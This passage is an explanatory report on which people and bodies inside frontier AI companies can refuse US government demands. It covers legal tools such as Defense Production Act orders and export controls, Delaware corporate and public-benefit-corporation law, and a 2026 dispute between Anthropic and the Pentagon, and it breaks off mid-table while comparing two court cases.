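# Who inside a frontier AI developer can refuse a government demand

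## What counts as a government demand, and what counts as refusing it?

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. It decides who may use its models and for what purposes. It also trains them to decline some requests, uses filters to catch misuse, and prohibits certain uses by contract. A defense ministry may want a model with fewer of these restrictions, the police may want a customer's conversations, and a government that thinks a model is dangerous may want it taken off the market.

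The person or group inside the company who then has to answer may be the chief executive, the general counsel (the company's top lawyer), the board of directors, or a safety officer. Some AI companies also have a trust or nonprofit that chooses some or all of the directors. Which of them can refuse depends on the company's own documents and just as much on the form of the demand, because a draft contract, a phone call and a court order leave very different amounts of room to refuse.

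In this report, a government demand is any request, contract term, threat or legal order by which a state tries to make a developer do or stop doing something. Refusing a demand includes declining it, contesting it in court, narrowing it, openly objecting to it or, in the extreme case, breaking a binding order. Whether a demand is legitimate is a separate question that depends on things like lawful authority, a proper public purpose and some independent check. A demand can be legally binding and still lack one of these.

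### Seven kinds of demand

The table covers US law, and it starts with the demands that leave a company the most lawful room.

| Demand | Who issues it | Does it bind at once? | How a company can contest it | Penalty for disobedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed contract term | The agency that is buying | No | Negotiate or walk away | None in law; the company loses the sale and risks retaliation |
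| Informal pressure | Any official, by letter, call or public remark | No | Ignore it, object, or sue if it amounts to unconstitutional coercion | None in law; the risk lies in what the official does next |
| National security letter (for customer records, not the content of messages) | Usually the FBI, without a judge | Yes | Ask a federal court to change it or set it aside | Contempt, once a court has ordered compliance |
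| Surveillance directive | The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, under a certification that a special court approves | Yes | Challenge it before that court | Contempt, once that court has ordered compliance |
| Search warrant | A judge, on probable cause | Yes | Ask the court to quash or narrow it | Contempt; agents may also seize the material |
| Defense Production Act order | The president, through federal agencies | Yes | Reject it on listed grounds, or comply under protest and sue | Up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both |
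| Export-control directive | The Commerce Department | Yes | Seek a license, appeal inside the department, or bring a narrow court claim | Civil fines; for willful violations, up to $1 million and 20 years in prison |

A company breaks no law by turning down a contract term. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts within 180 days, according to law professor Alan Rozenshtein's *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026). A developer that disliked the wording could keep its own terms and lose the business. In practice, the government can threaten much more than the loss of a contract. At a meeting in February, officials threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act and with a supply-chain-risk designation, which bars or restricts a supplier's products in national-security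 procurement, according to people familiar with the meeting cited in Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026).

Informal pressure has no legal force, but it often works because a legal order could follow. Rozenshtein argued that Hegseth did not need to win in court, since a credible threat might be enough to change what Anthropic did. Some accounts do not clearly distinguish the threat from the order. The lawyers Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026) wrote in *From Clipper Chips to Claude* that the government had invoked the Act, whereas Lawfare, a publication on national-security law, reported that the administration had apparently dropped the threat by that Friday and turned to the designation. The law provides some protection against such pressure. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not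 coerce private parties into punishing or suppressing speech that the officials dislike. It's unclear how far that helps an AI developer, partly because courts have not settled whether training a model counts as speech.

Binding demands differ in an important way, which is whether the government must go to a judge before it can penalize anyone for disobeying. It must do so for national security letters and surveillance directives. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved the government's procedures for up to a year at a time, without ruling on each target. The government could then direct communication service providers to help it collect the messages of foreigners abroad. Whether a chatbot's maker is such a provider depends on a statutory definition, which a pending Senate bill would narrow.

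Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, but a provider that refused to comply with an existing directive would probably lose in court. The lapse left existing directives in force until their own expiry dates, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). It also preserved the provider's right to challenge them, the court's power to compel compliance and punish refusal, and the provider's protection from customers' lawsuits. In 2008 the same court read similar wording in an earlier expired law the same way. The current orders run until March 17, 2027, according to the newsletter Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* Some commentators thought providers might stop cooperating after the lapse, and the Director of National Intelligence has urged Congress to renew the law soon so that companies don't refuse.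 As of early December, Congress had not renewed it and providers still had to hand over data, according to the community news site anoni.net's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). If the orders expire with no new law, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target.

Search warrants and national security letters let the government obtain information that a company already holds, but they are poorly suited to making it rebuild a product. When the FBI wanted Apple to write software that would unlock iPhones, in 2015 and 2016, it relied on the All Writs Act, an old procedural statute that lets courts fill gaps in their powers. In one of those cases, a magistrate judge in New York denied the government's request.

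### The Defense Production Act and export controls

The Korean War-era Defense Production Act gives the government a stronger legal basis than the FBI had. Its Title I contains two powers. The priority power lets the government go ahead of other customers for something a company already sells, and agencies use it routinely. The other power lets the president make a company accept contracts, and lets him allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks the national defense needs. The government has rarely used the allocation part since the 1950s, as Rozenshtein notes, citing the work of James Baker, a former military appeals judge, so nobody knows exactly where the limits are.

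A company that receives a rated order, meaning one with a government priority attached, must normally accept it, and on terms no worse than it gives comparable customers. FEMA's *Mandatory Acceptance and Rejection Orders* reproduces that rule. Unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise, a company may reject an order for an item it does not supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. Under *Mandatory acceptance of an allocation order* in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, a company must "accept and comply" with allocation orders, subject to exceptions in the same rule.

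Whether an agency can order a model without its safeguards depends on which safeguards it wants removed. If it only wants the contractual limits gone, the government would argue that this is the same model under different terms, and that the allocation power covers conditions of sale. The developer would answer that its limits are part of the service and that it sells an unrestricted version to nobody. Rozenshtein thinks neither argument is decisive, though the breadth of the allocation language arguably favors the government. If the agency wants the company to retrain the model until it stops refusing, that looks much more like a new product, and the statute nowhere clearly lets the government compel one. The government could reply that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. But courts have lately been skeptical of agencies that find vast powers in vague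 statutes, and forced retraining would also raise the free-speech question.

Testing any of this puts a developer's executives at personal risk. The U.S. Code's *Penalties* section for Title I applies to "any person" who willfully fails to do what an order requires. The $10,000 fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but a chief executive could face a year in prison. Officials may also ask a court for an injunction, at least under the Energy Department's version of the rules, which FindLaw reproduces. Rozenshtein therefore expects a company to comply under protest and immediately ask for a temporary restraining order, which a court can sometimes grant within days.

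The Act's main powers were due to expire on September 30, 2026. In early September, a stopgap law extended the defense-production authorities, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026). Draft text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) set the new expiry date at December 11. A pending bill would add five years to the original date and attach conditions to the use of Title I, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*.

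Export controls probably leave a developer the least room to refuse, though the Defense Production Act gets more attention. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for foreign nationals, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called it the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Anthropic said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. A company under such an order can apply for a license or appeal within the department, but it ordinarily has to comply while it does so. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also exempts most such decisions from the usual court review of agencies, which leaves constitutional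 claims and claims that the department exceeded its powers.

### Ways of refusing

Most refusals involve no lawbreaking. Roughly from the safest to the most dangerous, a developer can:

- Decline a contract or let one lapse. Google did this in 2018 with Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used machine learning to analyze drone footage, after thousands of employees had signed a petition and about a dozen had resigned.
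- Object in public. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device to which federal agencies would hold a key. Technology companies and civil-liberties groups campaigned against it, an AT&T researcher demonstrated a flaw in 1994, and by 1996 the plan was effectively dead.
- Comply narrowly, handing over exactly what the order names and nothing else.
- Go to court, either before complying or while complying under protest.
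- Withdraw the product, so that there is nothing left to modify or hand over.
- Disobey openly and take the penalty.

These forms overlap. In 2016, when a court ordered Apple to build software to bypass the protections on a dead attacker's iPhone, the chief executive, Tim Cook, published an open letter while the company's lawyers fought the order. Lee and colleagues take the episode as proof that the government's power over product design has practical limits, but it is weak evidence for that. The FBI bought a tool from somebody else and dropped the case before the court ruled, so Apple gained time but never got an answer on the law. Apple was also not openly disobeying the order, because it was asking the court to withdraw it.

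Withdrawing a product is harder to classify, because it can be either obedience or refusal. Anthropic obeyed the June directive and went further than it required, cutting off every customer, including Americans, rather than trying to sort users by nationality.

### Who decides, who can block, who can replace

In a hypothetical case, an agency writes to a developer on Monday and asks for a copy of its best model, without the safeguards, by Friday.

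The chief executive who receives the letter has the power to decide, which is the authority to commit the company to comply or to refuse. Suppose he agrees to comply. The company's rules require the head of security to approve any transfer of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and she withholds her approval. She has the power to block, which means she can stop compliance by withholding a consent or an action that it needs. She cannot refuse the agency in the company's name or make the chief executive change his mind.

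The power to replace is the authority to remove and appoint the people who decide. The board can dismiss the chief executive, and whoever elects the board can change its members. This power is slow, though it looks like the strongest of the three. To use it before Friday, directors would have to learn of the letter, meet, agree and find a successor, and secrecy rules may keep the letter from them.

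These powers also conflict. If the chief executive can fire the head of security and appoint someone more agreeable, he can end her block, unless the company's documents protect her job or require a second consent from someone he can't dismiss.

If the letter is a request, anyone with the power to block it can do so without legal risk to the company. Blocking an order under the Defense Production Act does not excuse the company from complying, and it may expose more senior people to liability. The Energy Department's rules, in FindLaw's copy, forbid anyone to "permit another person" to leave out a required act. An executive who let the head of security hold up a valid order might also be breaking such a rule.

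### Capture and coercion

The allocation of these powers can go wrong in two ways. Capture occurs when the company's leaders use its authority for their own ends, such as by willingly complying with an illegitimate demand or refusing a legitimate one. Coercion occurs when the state obtains compliance by threatening the company or the people who decide.

Capture and coercion can both start from the same Monday letter. Suppose the agency wants the model to spy on the government's political opponents. It is capture if the chief executive agrees because an official has promised him a favor, and coercion if he wants to refuse but the official tells him that by Friday the company will lose every federal customer and he will be under investigation himself. Refusing can also be capture, for example if the agency had a lawful and sensible reason to test the bare model for a dangerous flaw and he refused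 because the result would embarrass him.

Letting an outside body remove the chief executive within days can help prevent capture, because the body can quickly replace one who sells out to the agency. But when an honest chief executive refuses a demand, officials can pressure the same body to install someone who will sign. Making the chief executive impossible to remove and letting him refuse alone can help prevent coercion, because officials gain nothing by pressuring the board. However, the board then can't stop him if he decides to comply.

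Some safeguards avoid this problem. If three people must each consent before the weights leave, an agency has to coerce all three, and a corrupt chief executive has to persuade the other two, so the rule helps against both failures when the demand is bad. It works less well for the lawful safety test, because any one of the three could delay it past Friday for their own reasons.

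## Does the chief executive or the board have the power to refuse?

The chief executive usually answers a government demand first. But Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both incorporated in Delaware, where a chief executive's authority comes from the board. Section 141(a) of the state's corporation law puts a company's "business and affairs" under the board's management or direction. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers* does not list a chief executive's powers. Section 142 leaves officers' duties to the bylaws, which are the company's internal rules, and to board resolutions.

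The directors can therefore overrule the chief executive's answer to the Monday letter, whether he agreed or refused, and can dismiss him. His contract may entitle him to money if they dismiss him, but it won't normally keep him in the job. Apple is a California corporation and Microsoft a Washington one, and those states also put the board in charge.

A company can change this default in its charter, the founding document it files with the state. The charter can give some of the board's powers to someone else, or give certain directors extra votes. In principle, a developer could use its charter to give one named director the final decision on government demands.

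### When the chief executive can answer alone

A chief executive can do many things without a board vote, including hiring lawyers to fight. In *Rainbow Mountain, Inc. v. Begeman*, a 2019 order from the Delaware Court of Chancery, a man being sued by the company argued that its president needed a board majority's approval to hire a law firm. The judge disagreed because the bylaws let the president sign contracts and run the business at his own discretion, except where the board had limited him. The judge added that even if the president had only the implied powers of his office, which cover a company's usual and ordinary business, nothing suggested that hiring a lawyer was unusual.

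So a chief executive with similar bylaws could have lawyers working on the Monday letter that afternoon. He could probably also turn down a proposed contract term, since negotiating with customers is ordinary business. But he can't change how the company itself is governed. In a case summarized by the law firm Morris James, a president and chief executive tried to remove a board member, and the court held that his inherent authority over day-to-day matters did not include that power.

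It's less clear whether the chief executive could agree to the letter on his own, because courts have no sharp test for what counts as ordinary business. Selling an agency access on the usual terms surely does. Handing over a complete copy of the weights without safeguards might not, since a developer may own nothing more valuable and can't take the copy back. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, an officer can also bind the company without actual authority if the outsider reasonably believed he had it. If a court later ruled that he had overstepped, the agency would already have had the weights for months.

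Directors can pass a resolution in advance, for example that the company will not give model weights to any government without a board vote. This takes almost no effort and turns the board's general authority into a specific power to block. But a later majority can repeal the resolution, perhaps under pressure from officials, and it does little unless the staff who control the servers know about it.

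### Can the board act by Friday?

Under Delaware's default rules, a majority of all the seats on a board makes a quorum, and a majority of the directors present decides. On a seven-seat board, four directors can meet by telephone and three of them can commit the company. The board can also act without a meeting if every director consents in writing. A single director can block this by refusing to sign, but the others can still outvote that director at a meeting.

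Courts enforce the formal rules for board decisions. In the Delaware case *Applied Energetics v. Farley* (2020), the only remaining director on a three-seat board had signed papers giving himself 25 million shares and a $150,000 annual salary. The court held both grants invalid because one director out of three could not make a quorum, with or without a meeting. It also explained that every director is entitled to know when the board is meeting, and that courts can undo decisions made at a secret or improperly called meeting.

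A chief executive who wants to comply can't obtain a board decision by phoning three sympathetic directors out of seven. Mass resignation would not obviously help the directors who want to refuse. If four of the seven quit in protest, the remaining three can fill the empty seats but can do little else until they have done so. In the meantime, the chief executive keeps whatever authority he already had.

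A committee would be quicker than the full board. The board can give a committee of one director nearly all its powers, but not the power to change the bylaws or to approve matters that must by law go to stockholders. A standing committee on government demands could meet within the hour, but an agency would then have fewer people to persuade or threaten.

The bigger problem may be that the directors don't know what the chief executive has agreed to. The Delaware Code fully protects directors who rely in good faith on officers' reports. If he describes the Monday letter as a routine contract change, directors who believe him have little reason to object, and they probably won't be liable for what follows.

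### What directors owe when a demand arrives

The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains that Delaware judges generally defer to directors who act loyally and carefully. Under this approach, known as the business judgment rule, a court won't make directors pay for a decision that turned out badly if they informed themselves, had no personal stake and acted in good faith.

A refusal that loses the company money can fit well within that rule. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) quotes decisions under which directors of an ordinary corporation must pursue its long-term value for stockholders and may consider other people's interests only as a means to that end. But directors have latitude in judging long-term value. They could reasonably believe that stripping a model's safeguards for one agency would drive away foreign customers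 and the company's best researchers or bring years of lawsuits, and they don't have to be right. They would be at greater legal risk if the minutes recorded that the board expected refusing to hurt stockholders in the long run and intended to refuse anyway.

However, directors of a Delaware company may not choose to break the law. After an explosion at a Massey Energy coal mine killed 29 miners in 2010, stockholders tried to stop the company's sale. They accused its chief executive, Don Blankenship, of flouting safety law because he thought he knew more about mines than the regulators did. In *Massey Energy Company* (2011), the judge, Leo Strine, wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers." He said directors who dislike a law can lobby to change it, but until it changes they must try in good faith to make the company comply. He was ruling on a preliminary motion and did not find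 that Massey's directors had breached their duties.

An AI developer's board may sincerely believe that it understands a model's dangers better than the Commerce Department does. That is an awkward reason to refuse, because Blankenship believed much the same about his mines. The directors might reply that their refusal costs the company money, whereas Massey was allegedly cutting corners for profit. Strine's best-known sentence on the subject does concern companies that seek profit by violating the law. But he also wrote, with no obvious exception for conscience, that directors have no room to flout the law governing the company's affairs.

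Directors can still fight an order by lawful means. If they honestly think an agency's order is invalid, they can argue that resisting it is not knowingly breaking the law. That argument is much weaker once a judge has ordered compliance, because even a mistaken court order is generally binding until a court lifts it.

A Delaware charter can protect directors from having to pay damages for carelessness, and Massey's covered even gross negligence, but it can't protect them if they were disloyal or knowingly violated the law. According to a treatise that Strine cited, a company may cover an officer's criminal fine only if, among other conditions, he had no reasonable cause to believe his conduct was unlawful. A chief executive who openly defied a valid Defense Production Act order might therefore have to pay the fine himself.

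Other jurisdictions may be more lenient with directors. Allen Matkins' *What Vice Chancellor Strine Got Wrong In Massey Energy Co* cites an essay by the law professor William Moon, who calls Nevada and the Cayman Islands "corporate lawbreaking havens." But incorporating in Nevada would not reduce the federal penalties. At most, it would make it harder for stockholders to punish the directors too.

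### What a public benefit corporation adds

Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are public benefit corporations. Sections 362 and 365 of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* require their directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the charter. A board that refuses a demand in order to protect the public therefore doesn't have to justify the refusal as a way to protect the share price.

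Directors who try to strike this balance have strong legal protection. Under section 365(b), a director satisfies his duties if his decision is informed and disinterested, and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." The first written Delaware decision on how this works came in July 2026, when the Court of Chancery ruled in a case about MPower Financing, a company that lends to international students. MPower was short of cash, and a committee of its directors approved a rescue that could raise two lenders' stake from about 25 percent to nearly 85 percent. Other stockholders sued.

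The court held that directors of a public benefit corporation have no duty to get stockholders the best available price when control changes hands, because a duty to maximize one interest would contradict their duty to balance three. It dismissed the case. The plaintiffs had conceded that the committee was disinterested and had challenged only its search for a better deal. To succeed, they needed to allege that the directors had failed to inform themselves about all three interests, according to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco explain in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (2026) that the court read the "sound judgment" clause as excluding only decisions that amount to waste.

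Section 365(b) covers any decision that requires the board to balance stockholders' interests, the interests of people affected and the company's charter purpose. It would therefore cover refusing an agency for the public's sake, although the MPower case did not involve a government demand. A careful board would record how the refusal affects all three. Cooley points out that MPower won because of what the plaintiffs left out of their complaint, so a company with sparse minutes shouldn't rely too heavily on the ruling.

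The same protection covers a board that complies with the demand. Directors could decide that giving the military a better model serves humanity, and a court would probably defer to that judgment. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law*, a set of slides from a July 2026 conference in Hamburg, makes the general point that corporate form "confers discretion without directing its exercise."

Very few people can enforce the balancing duty. Section 365(b) rules out any duty to the people who are supposed to benefit. Under section 367, only stockholders can sue, and they must together own at least 2 percent of the shares. In a private company worth $1 trillion, that is $20 billion of stock. If the company is listed on a national exchange, the threshold is the lesser of 2 percent of the shares or $2 million of stock, so going public would let many more investors sue. A customer whose conversations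 went to the police still couldn't sue under this section without owning shares. The investors who can sue may also care more about a contract the company lost by refusing than about safeguards the board gave up by complying.

### Must directors ever refuse?

The chief executive and the board must refuse a demand if complying would break the law. Where federal privacy law forbids a provider to hand over a customer's messages without a warrant, an official's informal request doesn't lift that ban, and directors who knowingly approved the handover would breach their fiduciary duty under *Massey*.

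It's hard to derive a duty to refuse from these rules in other cases. A board that gives up the company's safeguards after an informed discussion has probably satisfied the law, even if most employees and half the country think it behaved terribly.

Directors lose much of this protection if they have a personal stake in the decision. In principle, this helps against capture, because a director who votes to comply in return for a favor is not disinterested. It might also help a little against coercion. Massey's stockholders argued that directors who feared personal liability had a conflict of interest when they approved a sale that might end the claims against them. Strine saw "some force" in the argument, though he doubted that the stockholders would win. A director could have a similar conflict if he voted to comply after officials threatened to investigate him personally. That is only an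 analogy, and a stockholder would have to find out about the threat and sue over it, probably long after Friday.

### When the chief executive can replace the board

The board's power to dismiss a chief executive is much weaker if he has enough votes to remove the directors. By default in Delaware, whoever holds a majority of the votes can remove directors without giving a reason, unless the board has staggered terms. Removal can be quick once someone has the votes. At Applied Energetics, holders of 58 percent of the stock delivered written consents that removed the sole director and filled all three seats.

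Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, chairman and chief executive, has the power to refuse. Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists about 2.196 billion Class A shares and 342 million Class B shares as of April 24. Class A shares carry one vote each and Class B shares carry ten, so Class B had about 61 percent of the votes with 13.5 percent of the stock. Zuckerberg owns nearly all the Class B shares, according to the shareholder proposal in PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*.

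Other investors have tried without success to give every Meta share an equal vote. Supporters claim that 84 percent of outside shareholders backed the change in 2024, according to PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. Boardroom Alpha describes another such proposal, which Meta's board opposed in 2026. Barchart's *Meta Platforms Investors Reject Proposals as Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI* (2026) reports that shareholders rejected a slate of outside investors' proposals at that year's meeting. Meta's directors could outvote Zuckerberg on a government demand, but they might then lose their seats.

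At Alphabet, Google's parent, Sundar Pichai would answer the Monday letter as chief executive. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have together held slightly more than half of the votes in recent years, enough to replace the board, but neither has a majority alone. If they disagreed with each other about Pichai's answer, the board would make the final decision unless one of them won over enough other stockholders.

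SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, looks more like Meta. Elon Musk is its chief executive, and the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, says its recent stock-market listing concentrated power with him. (The same report says Anthropic's planned listing would give its seven founders, voting as a bloc, 50.1 percent on key matters.) xAI dropped its status as a Nevada public benefit corporation after about a year. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* describes xAI's safety commitments as "spare."

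Microsoft has no controlling stockholder. Each share has one vote, and the largest holders are fund managers with far less than a majority. The board can overrule or dismiss the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and he doesn't have the votes to remove the directors in response. Dismissal can still fail for other reasons, as it did in 2023 when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and he returned within days.

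Zuckerberg and Musk are therefore almost impossible to remove as chief executives, which makes them hard to coerce but also hard to stop if they want to comply. Microsoft's directors could stop Nadella, but officials could pressure the directors.

### Apple in 2016 and Lavabit in 2013

Apple had no controlling stockholder when it refused to help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Tim Cook, its chief executive, publicly defended the refusal in an open letter, but that doesn't show whether the directors voted on it. They could easily have defended it to stockholders, since Apple sold its phones partly on their security.

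Nine days after the order, Apple's lawyers told the magistrate judge that the All Writs Act did not let her make a company write new software and that forcing Apple to do so would violate the First Amendment. An Apple manager estimated in a sworn statement that the job would take six to ten engineers and other employees two to four weeks.

Those few people had a power to block that no bylaw gave them. In a letter that Lee and colleagues quote, Cook complained that the engineers who had built the iPhone's encryption would be ordered to weaken it. In March the New York Times reported, from interviews with current and former employees, that some engineers might refuse the work or quit. This could have delayed compliance considerably, because outsiders would have needed time to learn the system. But refusals or resignations would have been a poor legal defense for Apple, which would still have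 had to show the judge that it had made a real effort to comply.

The government asked for a postponement the day before the hearing and dropped the case a week later, so Cook never had to choose between obeying a final order and defying it.

Ladar Levison, who owned and ran a small encrypted email service in Texas called Lavabit, had to choose whether to comply with a government demand. In June 2013 a federal court ordered Lavabit to help investigators record data about one customer's messages, though not their contents. The customer was almost certainly Edward Snowden, who had just leaked documents about American surveillance. Levison didn't give the investigators what they wanted, so in July they got a warrant for Lavabit's encryption keys, which could have exposed the traffic of all its roughly 400,000 users. He went to an early hearing without a lawyer.

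In August the judge ordered Levison to hand over the keys. He delivered them as 11 printed pages in tiny type, which the FBI could not practically use, and the judge imposed a fine of $5,000 a day. Two days later Levison handed over a usable copy, and the day after that he shut the service down. In 2014 an appeals court upheld the contempt finding. It never decided whether the government had been entitled to the keys, because Levison had not properly raised that argument in the lower court.

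Because Levison was Lavabit's sole owner, officials had no board to pressure, and nobody could replace him with someone more agreeable. But he also had nobody to share the fine or make sure the company's best arguments reached the judge in time. Closing Lavabit kept the government from using the keys on future messages, and Levison could do it in a day because he owned the business. The chief executive of a frontier developer could perhaps withdraw a model that quickly, but dissolving the company would ordinarily require a board decision and a stockholder vote. A fine of $5,000 a day would also barely affect him, so a judge who wanted him to comply would have to set a far larger one or threaten him with jail.

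## Who decided when the US government pressed AI developers in 2026?

The US government pressed Anthropic twice in 2026, over a military contract in February and over two new models in June. In the public accounts of both disputes, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, gave most of the answers himself, though unlike Ladar Levison he had a board, co-founders and many lawyers. Anthropic refused the February demand and was penalized. In June it turned down an informal request, then obeyed a legal order within five hours.

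### The Pentagon's ultimatum

The fullest account of the February dispute is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), where Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's model, since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the Defense Department allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see how the department used Claude and had no technical way to enforce the limits.

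In the fall of 2025, the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. From December 4 to March 4, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, argued about them by email and traded draft contract language. Amodei wrote that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

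One exchange in December did lasting damage. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Michael asked whether Anthropic would let its ban on autonomous weapons stop Claude from shooting down missiles headed for the United States. People familiar with the administration said Amodei answered that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. An Anthropic spokesman called this "patently false" and said every draft the company proposed had allowed missile defense. Michael later said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had wanted the department to call them in real time for permission to make an exception. If he is right, Anthropic was asking for a say in particular operations, which goes well beyond prohibiting certain uses.

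On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable," but said he had other vendors who had never raised them. Hegseth gave Anthropic until about 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and every other agency, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

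The Pentagon sent new contract language during the week, but an Anthropic spokesperson said the language had made "virtually no progress" on the main issues (Fortune, 2026). On Thursday, Amodei published a statement that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" to the demand. Michael then wrote on X that Amodei had a "God-complex" and wanted to control the military personally (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards*).

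At 3:47 p.m. on Friday, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies like the Defense Department six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful during that period. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

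The penalties began immediately. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on a shared government platform that day, and the Treasury, the State Department, Veterans Affairs and others cut the company off within about a week. Anthropic later gave the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, evidence of potential cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. (The administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.)

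But Michael kept negotiating. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. On the morning of March 4, the day Anthropic received notice of it, Michael emailed Amodei what appears to have been updated contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Lin found this hard to reconcile with Michael's memo of two days earlier, in which he called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. The email also suggests that the Pentagon thought Amodei could still commit the company to a deal.

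### Did Amodei refuse alone?

Lin's account of the negotiations doesn't mention a vote by Anthropic's board, advice from the company's lawyers, or any role for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect some of the directors. The only lawyers it mentions in the talks are the Pentagon's, and Michael said he had reviewed a draft with them. The main press reports don't describe any role for the board or the trust either.

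This is only weak evidence that Amodei decided alone. Lin worked from records the government had compiled and statements the parties chose to file, and Anthropic had no obvious reason to file its board minutes. The ultimatum allowed three days, but the disagreement had been going on for months, so the directors had time to discuss it. They presumably knew that the Pentagon was threatening to cut the company off from every defense contractor. They may have voted to refuse, or listened to Amodei and raised no objection.

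Amodei probably didn't need a board vote to turn down a contract term, but the threatened penalties make this less clear, because a decision that could cost the company billions of dollars is not very ordinary. If the directors did consider it, they could easily have justified refusing by citing the company's public purpose. Anthropic argued that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded."

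Nobody inside Anthropic publicly overruled or replaced Amodei. Hegseth and Michael attacked him by name, but none of these accounts describes officials going around him to the directors or trustees. So the episode shows that a chief executive can hold out for a week under heavy public pressure, but not whether a board would have held out if officials had pressed its members one by one.

### OpenAI's agreement

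OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, initially sided with Anthropic. On the Friday of the deadline, he told CNBC that he mostly trusted Anthropic, questioned the Pentagon's threats, and suggested that OpenAI and most of the field had the same red lines. That night he announced that OpenAI had agreed to deploy its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to the news site Semafor.

Altman said the agreement also ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon "agrees with these principles, reflects them in law and policy," he wrote, and OpenAI had put them into the agreement. It's hard to tell from this whether OpenAI won the limits that Anthropic had been refused. It did if the agreement forbids those uses even when the law allows them. If the agreement only restates current law and policy, a later administration could change the policy and allow those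 uses. Anthropic had rejected the Pentagon's compromise language because it came with "legalese" that would let officials disregard the safeguards at will.

Amodei thought OpenAI had accepted something of that kind. In a memo to Anthropic's employees, which the press later obtained, he called the deal's safeguards "safety theater" and said that much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon had been saying about it was lies. OpenAI was a rival that had just taken Anthropic's customer, so his view of the contract is not independent.

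OpenAI had made the larger concession earlier, when it let the military use its models for "all lawful uses" on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, after months of internal deliberations, as Semafor reported. People familiar with the matter said the company was comfortable without contractual limits because it had built so many safeguards into the models. Semafor didn't identify who took part in those deliberations or mention OpenAI's board or the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the board's appointment. Altman was the public face of the February agreement.

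OpenAI's agreement also reduced the effect of Anthropic's refusal. Amodei could withhold Claude, but he couldn't stop the Pentagon from buying something similar, as Hegseth had told him at their meeting. Before the deadline, employees of OpenAI and Google wrote in an open letter that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in." Even if a developer's board fully supports a chief executive who refuses, the government can still turn to a more willing competitor.

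### Why two courts reached different results

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9, because the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk under two different laws.

| | District court in California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law the Pentagon used | Section 3252 of Title 10, a military procurement law | Section 4713 of Title 41, from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
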